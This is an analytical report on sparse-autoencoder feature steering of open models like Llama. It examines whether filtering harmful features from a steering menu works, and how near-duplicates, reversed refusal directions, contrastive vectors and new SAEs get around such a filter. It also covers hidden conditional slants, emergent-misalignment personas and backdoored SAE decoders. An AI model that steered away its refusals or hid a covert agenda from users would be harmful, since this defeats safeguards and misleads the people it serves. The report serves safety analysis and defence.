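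| Available feature | Similarity to the withheld one | Strength needed | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Near-opposite | −0.8 | −5 | 3 |
| Loosely related | 0.3 | 13.3 | 12.7 |

Amplifying a loosely related feature is a poor substitute because it mostly affects other concepts, and amplifying it enough to produce the withheld one may ruin the model's writing. Near-duplicate features are a bigger problem for a filter. Goodfire found that amplifying one of them was usually enough to produce a behaviour, so the filter has to catch them all. If a concept has five near-duplicates and the filter catches each one 90% of the time, the chance that it misses at least one is 41%, assuming its mistakes are independent. The real chance may be lower, because near-duplicates probably have similar example passages and a filter would tend to judge them alike.

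The near-opposite in the table represents a protective feature. Subtracting a direction is the same as adding its opposite, so a user may be able to lower a protective feature instead of raising a harmful one. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that a model gave instructions for using cocaine after researchers at UC San Diego and MIT reduced the concept of refusal. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that a model explained how to rob a bank after the team enhanced a concept called "anti-refusal". A filter based on labels would probably remove "anti-refusal" and keep "refusal", although the two could be the same direction with the sign changed.

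Lowering a protective feature on a menu may work less well than those examples suggest. The researchers calculated their own directions, whereas someone using an SAE may have to lower several near-duplicate features at once to suppress a behaviour. Features that sound like opposites also don't necessarily point in opposite directions, because an SAE learns each one separately.

In principle, the features that remain in Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B can be combined to reproduce any direction exactly, including those Goodfire removed. The model's activity is a list of 4,096 numbers, and about 45,000 features remain, so some set of 4,096 features is enough unless all the remaining ones lie in a smaller space. This is impractical because it could take thousands of sliders, and the user would already have to know the target direction. Someone who knows the direction can add it directly, for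 example as a custom vector on Neuronpedia.

### Getting a direction from examples

The contrastive method described earlier can find a direction using only example texts, without an SAE. Suppose passages about bridges average (1, 2.1, 2.8) in the invented model, and other passages average (1, 0.3, 0.4). The difference is (0, 1.8, 2.4), which is three times the bridge direction the host deleted.

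A study of whether models can detect concepts that researchers insert into their activity, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), did this for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. For each concept $c$, the researchers gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word. They recorded its activity $h_c$ at the last token and subtracted the average activity $\bar{h}$ over 100 unrelated nouns:

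$$v_c = h_c - \bar{h}$$

Once the average was computed, each additional concept took one short prompt. The resulting vectors overlapped far more than random ones would. Their cosine similarities averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with about 0.014 for random vectors of 5,376 numbers. Pushing the model toward one concept will therefore often push it toward or away from others, which makes it harder to withhold a single concept cleanly.

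Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) introduced a more elaborate method in *Aggregate and conquer*, which *Science* published in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. The method starts from prompts labelled as involving the concept or not. For the concept of a conspiracy theorist, the team used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones.

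At each layer, they train a small predictor $f$ that reads the model's activity and estimates whether the concept is present. They then look for the direction in which a change in the activity would most affect the prediction. The gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ lists how quickly the prediction for prompt $i$ would change if each number in the activity $x_i$ rose slightly. Over $n$ prompts, the method combines these lists into a table:

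$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

The steering vector for that layer is the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction that $M$ stretches most. The predictor can learn patterns that a simple difference of averages would miss. Beaglehole and colleagues report that their method steered some concepts that earlier contrastive methods could not. They also add a vector at every layer, whereas Goodfire's SAEs worked at only one.

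The team located and steered 512 concepts in open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. The concepts fell into five classes:

- fears, such as fear of marriage or of buttons
- experts, such as a medievalist
- moods, such as boastful or detachedly amused
- preferences for places, such as Boston or Kuala Lumpur
- personas, such as Ada Lovelace

Finding a direction took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one A100, a data-centre GPU. The researchers have published their code.

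None of the five classes is a category of harm, so the figure of 512 is weak evidence about the concepts Goodfire removed. In a more relevant experiment, Beaglehole and colleagues steered the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, one of Ember's two models, toward harmfulness and dishonesty. They could combine these with a style, and got the model to produce Social Security numbers in Shakespearean English. The numbers passed online validity checks, though UC San Diego says it isn't clear whether they were real or made up. These individual examples don't establish how reliably the method works, but they show that people can steer the same model toward the kinds of concepts Goodfire withheld without using Goodfire's list.

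### What other SAEs contain

People who prefer to choose from labelled features can look for another SAE. Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope* page offers a set of SAEs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained for Llama 3.1 8B, covering the residual stream at every layer. Visitors can search the features by label. The SAEs are for the base version of the model, before Meta trained it to chat, so their directions may not work as well in the version Goodfire used. It is unknown whether they include features for graphic crime, explicit material or the other subjects that Goodfire removed.

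The SAEs that Arditi and Chen trained to find "misaligned persona" features are a closer match, because they are for the chat version of the model and those features fall fairly clearly under "malicious behaviours". But Goodfire never published a list of the features it removed, so nobody outside the company can match features from another SAE to them.

It is also unclear whether a withheld concept can be reached through Neuronpedia's copy of the SAE for the larger model. The *Goodfire · Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page lets visitors search and browse the features at layer 50, and has no notice about removed entries. It is unknown whether those entries appear as blanks, or whether a blank entry still has a direction that would affect the model if used for steering.

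Two SAEs for the same model can contain different concepts, so a concept absent from one may have a feature in another. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* notes that different teams mapping the same model reported different results. Goodfire also found that SAEs with fewer features were better for steering, so many concepts probably never had a separate feature for the company to remove.

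A single researcher can train a new SAE. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), Morise, of the electronics company Ricoh, trained one for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It has 65,536 features, about as many as Goodfire's. The training data was the model's activity on 77 million tokens, roughly the amount of text in 600 novels. Morise then used example texts to choose and combine features automatically, so the method didn't depend on the features being labelled correctly.

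He tested the method on a harmless task, steering the model to ask seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or about evidence. For four of the seven kinds, another model judged more than 90% of the questions to be of the intended kind at the best steering strength. Someone could use the same method with other example texts, and no filter on Goodfire's SAE would affect it.

### Can single neurons replace the list?

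Even a labelled menu might not require an SAE. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most individual neurons in large language models have one main job, a claim he calls a working hypothesis.

The neurons he means are units inside each layer of the model. Each one computes a number from the current activity, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. This is the same operation as adding a steering vector, except that the strength depends on the current activity. If a neuron has one clear function, its fixed vector can serve as a steering vector without any extra training.

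Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes, which appear in both. He argues that many other apparent mixtures arise because a neuron learns one pattern and then extends it. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

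His preliminary audit covered Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and he counts each "pole" separately. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his estimate that nearly 90% of the poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, with 2–4% still unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL. His 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

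The sampling error is only about four percentage points. The more serious doubt is about what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines this too loosely and says several of its examples still look like mixtures to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out on his Substack, thezvi, that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the two figures come from different models, tools and standards.

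Some later evidence supports part of the claim. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. This group is also at Goodfire and includes Cammarata, but it has published an atlas of neurons that outsiders can check. In a separate project, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

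Shone and Dunlap did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and their other post tested neurons as a way to steer models. They chose neurons using the passages that activated them, automated descriptions, and estimates of each neuron's contribution to the output. In open-weight models, the chosen neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. A Claude agent chose some of the neurons, so a person might need less expertise to find a useful one than these papers suggest.

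Neurons share some of the labelling problems of SAE features. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Its automated description, written from the text that activates it, doesn't mention John, so a user searching for the name would miss the neuron, and so would a filter.

Even if most neurons have one function, a concept may still need many neurons. Cammarata himself expects "deception" to break down into smaller parts that researchers will have to discover by looking. Nanda worries that a neuron with an innocent meaning could contribute to something harmful when it fires with others, so describing each neuron wouldn't guarantee a complete picture.

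That objection matters more to someone checking a model for safety, who needs to know that nothing harmful has been overlooked, than to someone looking for a particular concept, who can stop once a few neurons work. Dean Ball, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, imagines that if Cammarata is right, researchers could turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating and deceiving. Other people could use the same knowledge to turn those parts up. A host could leave neurons off its own menu, but anyone who downloads the model would still have them.

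### Does a hosted menu add to the risk?

Goodfire justified releasing its SAEs by arguing that the open models of 2024 were too weak for the SAEs to matter much for biological or persuasion risks. Anthropic's earlier point about access also applies. People who have a model's parameters can already prompt it, fine-tune it, or use any of the methods above, so a hosted menu would add very little.

The capability argument gets weaker as open models improve. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes Llama 3.3 70B as "not exactly a frontier model even then". Cammarata says he has found similar results for neurons in open models as large as Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. Neuronpedia already has a labelled SAE for Qwen3-32B.

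It is less clear whether newer models will also be easier to steer. The *Science* paper reports that newer and larger models were more steerable. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* notes that Llama 3.3 70B can sometimes recover from steering partway through a response, and warns that more capable models may resist it better. Both could be true if stronger models represent concepts more clearly but are also better at detecting when their output has gone wrong.

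Greater capability does little to answer the access argument, because a stronger open model is more dangerous to release however someone misuses it, including by fine-tuning. The case for a filter on a hosted menu needs evidence that the filter stops people who wouldn't use another route.

Such people probably exist, because the other routes take skill and hardware, while Ember's AutoSteer required only a short typed request. The one-minute figure for the *Science* method covers only finding the direction, and the user still has to run the model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 gigabytes, more than one A100 can hold. Smaller models need less, and UC San Diego says the method might work on some that run on a laptop.

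Prompting needs no special skill either, so the value of the filter also depends on whether steering can do things that prompting can't. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the leaders of the *Science* study, told MIT News that steering can. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several other methods, and concluded that even simple baselines beat SAEs at steering. In Morise's results, prompting did relatively well on two of the seven kinds of question, but steering did better on the others.

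For harmful requests, steering's one clear advantage over a plain prompt is that it can weaken refusals. Korznikov and colleagues found that steering with harmless features or random directions can also weaken them, so filtering out harmful concepts doesn't remove this advantage. A filter is most likely to stop people who want a specific harmful theme, rely on a hosted menu, and give up when a search returns nothing. This benefit is real but modest, and a single near-duplicate of the withheld concept left on the menu would undo it.

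A filter could block access to a concept much more effectively in a closed model. The method in the *Science* paper requires access to a model's internal activity, so it couldn't be tested on commercial models such as Claude. If a company offered a menu of features for a closed model, its customers couldn't average the model's activity, inspect its neurons or train another SAE. They would have only prompts, any fine-tuning the company sold, and the features on the menu.

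The company would still have to deal with near-duplicates and with protective features that users could lower. Anthropic avoided both problems by offering a single feature at a fixed strength in Golden Gate Claude.

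## Can a user install an agenda, or only a fixation?

Users of the public tools have installed fixations and personas, but nobody has shown that these tools can give a model an aim it pursues over many steps. The evidence on slants is mixed. Anthropic produced political slants by steering its own closed model, while a broad test of Ember's automatic steering measured changes in style.

A single striking reply can look like evidence of a fixation, a slant, a persona or an aim. Suppose someone steers a chatbot on behalf of Harbour Tea, an invented brand. If the chatbot brings up Harbour Tea when a user asks about tax returns, it has a fixation. If it handles the tax question normally but favours Harbour Tea whenever someone asks what to drink, it has a slant. If it answers everything in the voice of a Victorian tea merchant, it has a persona. If it shops online for the user and keeps finding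 ways to get Harbour Tea into the basket after the user removes it, it is pursuing an aim.

| Behaviour | What would show it | Shown by steering on a public tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | The concept turns up in answers to unrelated questions | Yes |
| Slant | Answers to many neutral questions lean the same way, compared with the unsteered model's answers | For style, but not yet for politics |
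| Persona | The model keeps one character's voice and attitudes across different questions | Yes, in selected examples |
| Aim | The model chooses actions that serve the aim over many steps, and tries another way when one fails | No |

A slant or an aim is an agenda if someone other than the reader set it. A persona is an agenda only if it includes a slant or an aim, as the tea merchant's presumably would.

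### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Golden Gate Claude ran on a closed model for about a day, so outsiders had little chance to measure it. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce it with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. He searched Neuronpedia for Eiffel Tower features in the SAEs that Arditi and Chen trained, and found 19 across seven layers. He started with the only clear one at layer 15, because features near the middle of a model tend to represent broader concepts than those near either end.

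Louapre first tried Neuronpedia's slider. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. But when he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 led to a clear mention of the tower. Anthropic had used five to ten times the feature's highest recorded activation, which here would have been about 25 to 50, but almost anything above 20 ruined the output. Louapre couldn't explain how Claude had tolerated such strong steering.

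He then looked for the best strength systematically. A language model, gpt-oss, gave each reply a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for mentioning the Eiffel Tower ($c$), for doing what the user asked ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). Louapre combined the marks with a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a model can't score well by writing incoherently about the tower or by writing a polished answer that never mentions it.

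Louapre tried each strength on 50 prompts. Below 5, the model behaved normally. Between 5 and 10, the tower began to appear while fluency fell, and above 10 the replies broke down into strings of the letter E. The best strength was 8.5, about half the typical length of the model's activation vectors at that layer. Korznikov and colleagues used a somewhat higher strength relative to the activations in their refusal tests, three-quarters of the average length, though at a different layer and with different features.

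On 400 new prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Louapre compared it with an unsteered Llama instructed in its system prompt to include a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response. The prompted model averaged 1.55 for fluency, and its combined score averaged 1.67, compared with 0.44 for the steered model. A reply that scores at least 1 on every measure has a combined score of at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that more than half of the steered replies scored 0 on at least one measure.

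Clamping the feature instead of adding it produced more mentions of the tower without lowering the other scores, and a lower temperature with a penalty for repeated tokens made the text more fluent. Steering two or even eight Eiffel Tower features at once was barely better than steering one. Louapre suspects that the features were redundant, although his noisy measurements may also have kept him from finding the best combination. The system prompt still worked better than any of these changes.

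The experiment is good evidence that an outsider can install a fixation, though not a reliable one, using features from a public site. It provides little evidence about agendas, because responses earned marks for any mention of the tower, flattering or not, and every prompt was a single request.

### Political slants

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports a more direct test of slant, on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model behind Golden Gate Claude. Esin Durmus and her colleagues steered 29 features related to social bias and political views while Claude answered multiple-choice questions, including some that asked for its opinion on abortion or immigration. At steering strengths between −5 and 5, Claude's scores on tests of general knowledge stayed fairly stable, so a change in its opinions within that range is unlikely to be a side effect of a general loss of ability.

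The table shows how much the share of each kind of answer changed, in percentage points, as the researchers raised three of the features from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | About −25 |
| Political neutrality and independence | +18 | +24 |

The pro-life feature changed Claude's answers about immigration more than five times as much as a feature about immigration did (3.9 points). Anthropic calls this an off-target effect. It is a nuisance for a developer trying to correct one bias, but it could help someone install an agenda, because a single slider shifts opinions on subjects its label doesn't mention.

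A developer could also install a slant by accident. Raising the neutrality feature brought anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic counts as neutral, but also made Claude choose anti-immigration answers more often. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased Claude's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. Other features reduced bias. Raising one for multiple perspectives and balance from 0 to 5 cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%.

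These effects are large, and the questions covered more than one topic, as a test for an agenda should. But choosing option A or B is much simpler than writing an essay or advising a voter, and the researchers didn't measure whether the slant carried over into ordinary prose. They also steered Claude while it read the question, which may have changed how it understood the question. Claude is closed, so the experiment doesn't establish that an Ember or Neuronpedia user could have done the same to Llama.

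### Personas

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, traced it to several "misaligned persona" features, including one for a toxic character.

In 2025, Arditi and Chen partly reproduced the finding in open-weight models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad medical advice and measured how this shifted the model's average activity. Then they ranked the 131,072 features of an SAE by how closely each feature's direction matched the shift. Using automated labels and steering tests, they chose ten features from the top 200 at layer 11 that seemed relevant to the bad behaviour.

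One of the ten features was active on jailbreak prompts that ask a chatbot to play an evil character. Arditi and Chen amplified it in the original Llama, which had not been trained on the bad medical advice. When they offered the model one wish, its answer was sabotage and mass destruction. Its choice of historical figures for a dinner party included several dictators and a serial killer. A second feature was active on passages about emotional manipulation, and amplifying it made Llama generate text about how it would control what people read if it ruled the world. Amplifying a third produced cheerful nonsense, including a paper clip that opens a rift to an ice cream parlour when folded 17 times.

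Removing all ten features from the fine-tuned model made its bad replies much less common, though it didn't eliminate them. The features therefore seem to help produce the persona. The steered replies also kept to the same character across quite different questions, which is the kind of evidence specified in the table. But these are a few examples that the researchers chose to show, and each is a single reply.

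Outsiders can try the same features using the SAEs listed on Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* page. Which personas a feature menu includes depends partly on the text used to train the SAE. Arditi and Chen included real chats and a small amount of misaligned text. They found far fewer features relevant to misalignment in comparison SAEs they trained on general text alone.

A persona direction from one model has a much weaker effect in another. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took such a direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its initial training. About 2.8% of the second model's replies were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions. The difference is real but so small that a casual user would probably not notice it.

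### An aim over many steps

The evil persona talked about plans for the world, but describing a plan in reply to one question is different from carrying it out. To show that steering had installed an aim, a researcher would have to give the model a long task with tools, such as booking travel or managing a budget, and compare its actions with and without steering. The steered model would have to keep taking actions that served the aim, even after a setback and without any prompt mentioning the aim.

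None of the experiments described so far installed an agenda. The closest is Goodfire's live demonstration with Kimi K2, which kept using its software tools while steered towards Gen-Z slang. This showed that a style can persist through several steps of work, but using slang doesn't require planning.

Steering seems poorly suited to installing an aim. Adding a vector gives the same push at every token, but an aim calls for different actions at different times, so the model would have to turn the constant push into a plan by itself. It might do this if a persona brought its goals as well as its voice, which is why the evil persona is worth testing on longer tasks. A prompt can state an aim in one sentence. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' deception game, the role assigned in the prompt gave Llama its reason to lie, and turning the deception features up or down didn't change the lie.

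### Coca-Cola and the beverages feature

In a 2025 conference talk, Bissell demonstrated what he called dynamic prompting. His program monitored a feature for beverages and consumer brands while Llama was generating text. If the feature became active, the program inserted an instruction for Llama to act as an assistant for the Coca-Cola Company and recommend the company's drinks.

Bissell asked which drinks go well with pizza. Llama began an ordinary list of popular drinks. When it reached soft drinks, the feature became active and the program inserted the instruction. Llama then recommended Coca-Cola as a classic match for pizza. Bissell told the audience that the user "wouldn't be able to see this", because the reply arrives as continuous text. He said that nobody was using Ember for advertising and that the example was only a demonstration. He guessed that Llama would otherwise have suggested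 a generic cola, but he didn't test this.

The demonstration used the beverages feature as a trigger, without amplifying any concept. The program could use the feature to detect when drinks had come up, but the feature couldn't specify whose drinks to recommend, so the prompt supplied that message. A filter on steerable features would have made no difference, because the program only needed to read the feature, and "beverages" is a harmless label anyway.

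Ember could also make the steering itself conditional, as in the earlier example of the model that talked like a pirate about whales. According to Goodfire's documentation, developers could combine conditions, so that a change applied only when two subjects came up together. They could also have Ember run their own code when a condition was met. A tool called AutoConditional built the condition from a plain description, such as "when the model talks about whales and penguins". A developer who also used AutoSteer could therefore have described both the trigger and the new behaviour in ordinary words, without choosing any features by hand.

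The same functions can protect users, as in Goodfire's defence against jailbreaks. Either way, the developer decides what to watch for and how the model should react.

### Why a condition hides a slant

A reader can notice a fixation in one reply, but may need many replies to notice a slant. Suppose an ordinary model recommends Harbour Tea in 20% of its answers about drinks and a steered one does so in 35%. A single recommendation would be unremarkable from either model. A tester would need about 140 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

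That calculation assumes the tester already suspects that the slant involves drinks. If only one conversation in 50 is about drinks, and the slant appears only in those, a tester using random conversations would need about 7,000 from each model to collect 140 about drinks. If the slant also requires a second subject that comes up in a tenth of those conversations, the number rises to 70,000. If the slant were constant across all topics, any 140 conversations would be enough.

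Applying steering only under a certain condition also removes the clues that usually reveal it. Golden Gate Claude was obvious because it brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A recommendation for cola in a conversation about pizza is relevant, and the user may even have asked for it. The condition limits the damage to the model's writing too. Louapre's model lost much of its fluency on every kind of request, but a model steered only during conversations about drinks would write normally the rest of the time. If the message comes from a prompt, as in Bissell's demonstration, the model may lose no fluency.

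Because the trigger is a feature rather than a word, a tester can't find it by checking a list of banned terms. The beverages feature might activate before the model writes the name of a drink. But features are imprecise, so the trigger could also miss some conversations about drinks or activate in an unrelated one, where an advertisement would look out of place.

### Who knows about the steering

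Someone who steers their own chat on Neuronpedia knows it is steered and sees the model's default reply next to the steered one. The steered reply may be slanted, but the user chose the slant and can switch it off. They can mislead other people only by passing the text on, for instance by posting the steered reply without the default one.

Customers of a business that uses a saved variant see only the finished text, which need not reveal that the model was steered. They might assume they are talking to ordinary Llama, or might not know which model it is. They have no default reply to compare it with and, as the Harbour Tea figures suggest, too few conversations of their own to notice a pattern.

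Goodfire has closed Ember, the service that made this easy. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can still do this, because it controls the model's activity as well as the prompt. Its customers depend on the company to tell them if it does.

### A tampered autoencoder

The person steering a model can also be the target. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed that whoever publishes an SAE can hide a behaviour in the file, and a developer who runs it inside an unmodified language model gets that behaviour too. In their harmless test, the model added a line that prints "Hello World" to code users had asked for.

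They altered only the decoder, the part of the SAE that turns features back into model activity. The encoder was unchanged, so each feature still activated on the same text. An automated label written from that text would be as accurate as before, and a developer checking the labels would see nothing wrong.

The tampering worked in three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B. At the typical layer, the extra line appeared in about nine answers out of ten, while the original SAEs never produced it. Another version was meant to add the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. It did so correctly on 98.6% of the test tasks at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, but on only 7.9% at another.

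Standard quality checks on an SAE would often have missed the change. In the nine SAEs that Ahlers and colleagues examined this way, the error in reconstructing the model's activity rose by less than 5%. However, one SAE for a Qwen model fell from 77% to 60% on another common measure.

How exposed a developer is depends on how they use the SAE. In the experiment, the SAE's copy replaced the model's own activity. Anthropic and Goodfire instead add back the error. With activity $x$, a tampered decoder $D'$ and feature values $h$, and with no feature changed, the later layers would receive:

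$$D'(h) + \big(x - D'(h)\big) = x$$

The tampering cancels out, and the model behaves as if the SAE weren't there. If the developer steers one feature, the only altered part that reaches the model is that feature's direction. This protection comes from the arithmetic, so nobody has to detect the tampering. But a publisher could alter the direction of a popular feature, so that turning up "politeness" also pushed the model towards something else.

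The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried one out on a public SAE. If someone did, the developer might unknowingly pass the publisher's agenda on to their customers.

### What a filter for harmful concepts would catch

Goodfire's three categories for removal would cover some of these cases. The evil persona and the emotional manipulation feature should count as malicious behaviours, if the labels described them accurately. The categories would not cover the Eiffel Tower, beverages, political neutrality or left-wing ideologies.

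Product loyalty, political slant and flattery therefore fall outside the categories unless someone labels them malicious. Flattery is perhaps the most surprising gap, because Goodfire's Bissell used a model that had become very sycophantic as his example of a change a developer would want to catch before releasing the model to millions of people. It isn't clear that Goodfire's screening of Ember's outputs would have helped, since a compliment or a recommendation for cola contains nothing harmful.

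Goodfire could have added categories for politics and brands, but that would have blocked legitimate uses. Anthropic needed political features to study bias, and used related ones to reduce it. A drinks company might reasonably want its chatbot to recommend its own drinks, and customers on its website would expect that. The same slant becomes deceptive when the chatbot claims to give independent advice. Whether the slant is an agenda depends on who set it and whether the reader knows. Neither is a property of the feature, so a filter that sorts features by concept cannot take them into account.

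### Would a system prompt do the same job?

One objection to limits on feature steering is that they do little to prevent agendas, because anyone who wants a slanted chatbot can write a system prompt. The prompt can be a single sentence, works on closed models as well as open ones, and doesn't require an SAE.

The evidence mostly supports this. In addition to Louapre's results, *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared prompting with AutoSteer on both of Ember's models in January 2025, using ten goals, such as "be professional" and "be creative", with 30 prompts for each. GPT-4o-mini scored every reply from 1 to 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence. AutoSteer moved the models towards the requested behaviour, which is evidence that a public tool can change style consistently. But adding the goal to the end of the prompt worked as well or better on most goals and left coherence intact, while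 AutoSteer on its own lowered coherence by about 0.6 points.

Combining the two produced the strongest behaviour, a gain of about 0.4 points, with a similar loss of coherence. On the larger model, having Llama pick three features from a list of search results worked better than AutoSteer, so AutoSteer's choice of features may explain part of the weakness. The study was a week-long project, and its author calls the numbers directional.

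In preliminary tests by Anthropic, prompting also changed Claude's answers on abortion and immigration about as precisely as steering did, with comparable side effects. Goodfire wrote that feature steering "enhances rather than replaces prompting". Bissell had all of Ember's features available but used a prompt to promote Coca-Cola.

Steering still has one advantage over a system prompt for someone who wants to hide an agenda. Readers normally can't see a system prompt, but a persistent user may talk the model into repeating it, and an investigator who obtains the full conversation can read it. Changing a feature adds no text to the conversation that could be repeated or read. The change is recorded in the developer's program, for example in the list of features and values in an Ember variant, but an investigator would have to know to ask for that record.

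Steering might also be harder to override. Other text in the conversation, including a user's own instructions, can sometimes cancel a system prompt, while steering continues at every token. A commenter on *Mind the Coherence Gap* hoped this could make models more secure and suggested that someone gather evidence. The same resistance would make a hidden slant harder for a reader to remove. A clumsy advertisement could be easier to spot in a prompted model, since Louapre noticed that his mentioned the Eiffel Tower without working it naturally into the answer.

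## What other limits could protect people?

Several other limits could protect people better than removing features from a menu, but none covers every harm. An output filter can stop dangerous text however the user got the model to write it. Testing a steered model before release can reveal that its refusals have weakened. A hidden agenda may involve no harmful text, so only disclosing or inspecting the steering does much to counter it.

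Nearly all of these limits depend on a host or developer who wants them to work. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave them out.

### Filtering prompts and outputs

McGrath wrote that Goodfire monitored and filtered both what users sent to Ember and what the model wrote back. On a steering service, the output filter matters more, because a user could amplify a feature for threats and then ask for a birthday message. The prompt would be harmless, so only the output filter could catch the misuse.

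*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an output filter adds, though no user was steering the model. It tested Llama Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, on a version of Llama 3 8B that had no safety training. The score was the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused, so a filter couldn't do well by blocking everything. On JailbreakBench, Llama Guard scored 56.0 when it checked only the prompts and 69.6 when it also checked the replies. Running both checks cut the model's speed from 208 tokens a second to 45.

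Ember returned the "brand identity" replies that Korznikov and colleagues published, although the filter's settings at the time are unknown. The replies' opening disclaimers and fictional framing could get them past a filter that gives too much weight to how a reply begins.

Morise also recommends safeguards that act after the model has written its answer, because a direction that makes a model safer may make it less safe when the sign is reversed. An output filter checks the text whichever sign the user chose. But a filter for dangerous text would still let through a recommendation for Harbour Tea.

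### Access for safety researchers

Goodfire let safety researchers ask for the features it had removed. This could let someone outside the company check whether the filter removed the right features, though it doesn't directly prevent misuse.

McGrath's page gives an email address for requests, with a promise to evaluate them "carefully to ensure responsible usage". It doesn't state the criteria, who made the decisions, or how many people applied. Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, the model card for the larger SAE, repeats the offer, also without criteria.

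The best use of this access would be to compare the effects of amplifying removed and surviving features under the same conditions. Korznikov and colleagues lacked this access. A host could reduce the risk of leaks by letting researchers steer with the removed features on its own computers instead of sending them a file.

### Limits on strength

A host can limit how far users turn a feature up or down. Goodfire's research preview kept every slider within the feature's highest recorded value, in either direction. Limits like this can prevent gibberish and the more extreme fixations. Neuronpedia's hourly limit on requests doesn't restrict how strongly people can steer.

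Capping steering strength just below the point where answers stop being fluent may not protect people, because refusals can weaken while a model still writes well. The judge in Korznikov and colleagues' main test counted incoherent replies as safe, so the roughly 4,600 replies it marked as harmful were coherent by its standard.

Their strength was fairly high, at three-quarters of the activity's average length, and the first version of the study included no lower strengths. A stricter limit on strength might have preserved more refusals. But the "brand identity" feature also overrode refusals at Ember's default strength, which Goodfire presumably chose because it gave usable answers.

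In a starker example from Li and colleagues, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised its harmful compliance rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak prompt raised it to 80%. Yet the two largest models they tested showed almost no change in general knowledge. A host that based its limit on general ability could easily miss the damage to refusals.

There may be no single safe limit on steering strength either. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, the strength at which random steering did the most damage varied between models and layers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) says there is little theory to explain how steering strength affects a model. For now, a host would have to find its limits by trial and error.

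Users can also get around a limit on individual sliders by combining features. If two features have directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ of length 1, with a cosine similarity of $\rho$, the length of the combined push is:

$$\|\alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2\| = \sqrt{\alpha_1^2 + \alpha_2^2 + 2\alpha_1\alpha_2\rho}$$

If each slider is limited to 5, two sliders for near-duplicate concepts with a similarity of 0.8 can produce a total push of about 9.5. The host should therefore limit the total change to the model's activity, counting any multiplier that applies to all the sliders.

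Strength limits are even less effective against agendas. A limit of 5 would have allowed every political slant that Anthropic produced in Claude without much harming its general knowledge.

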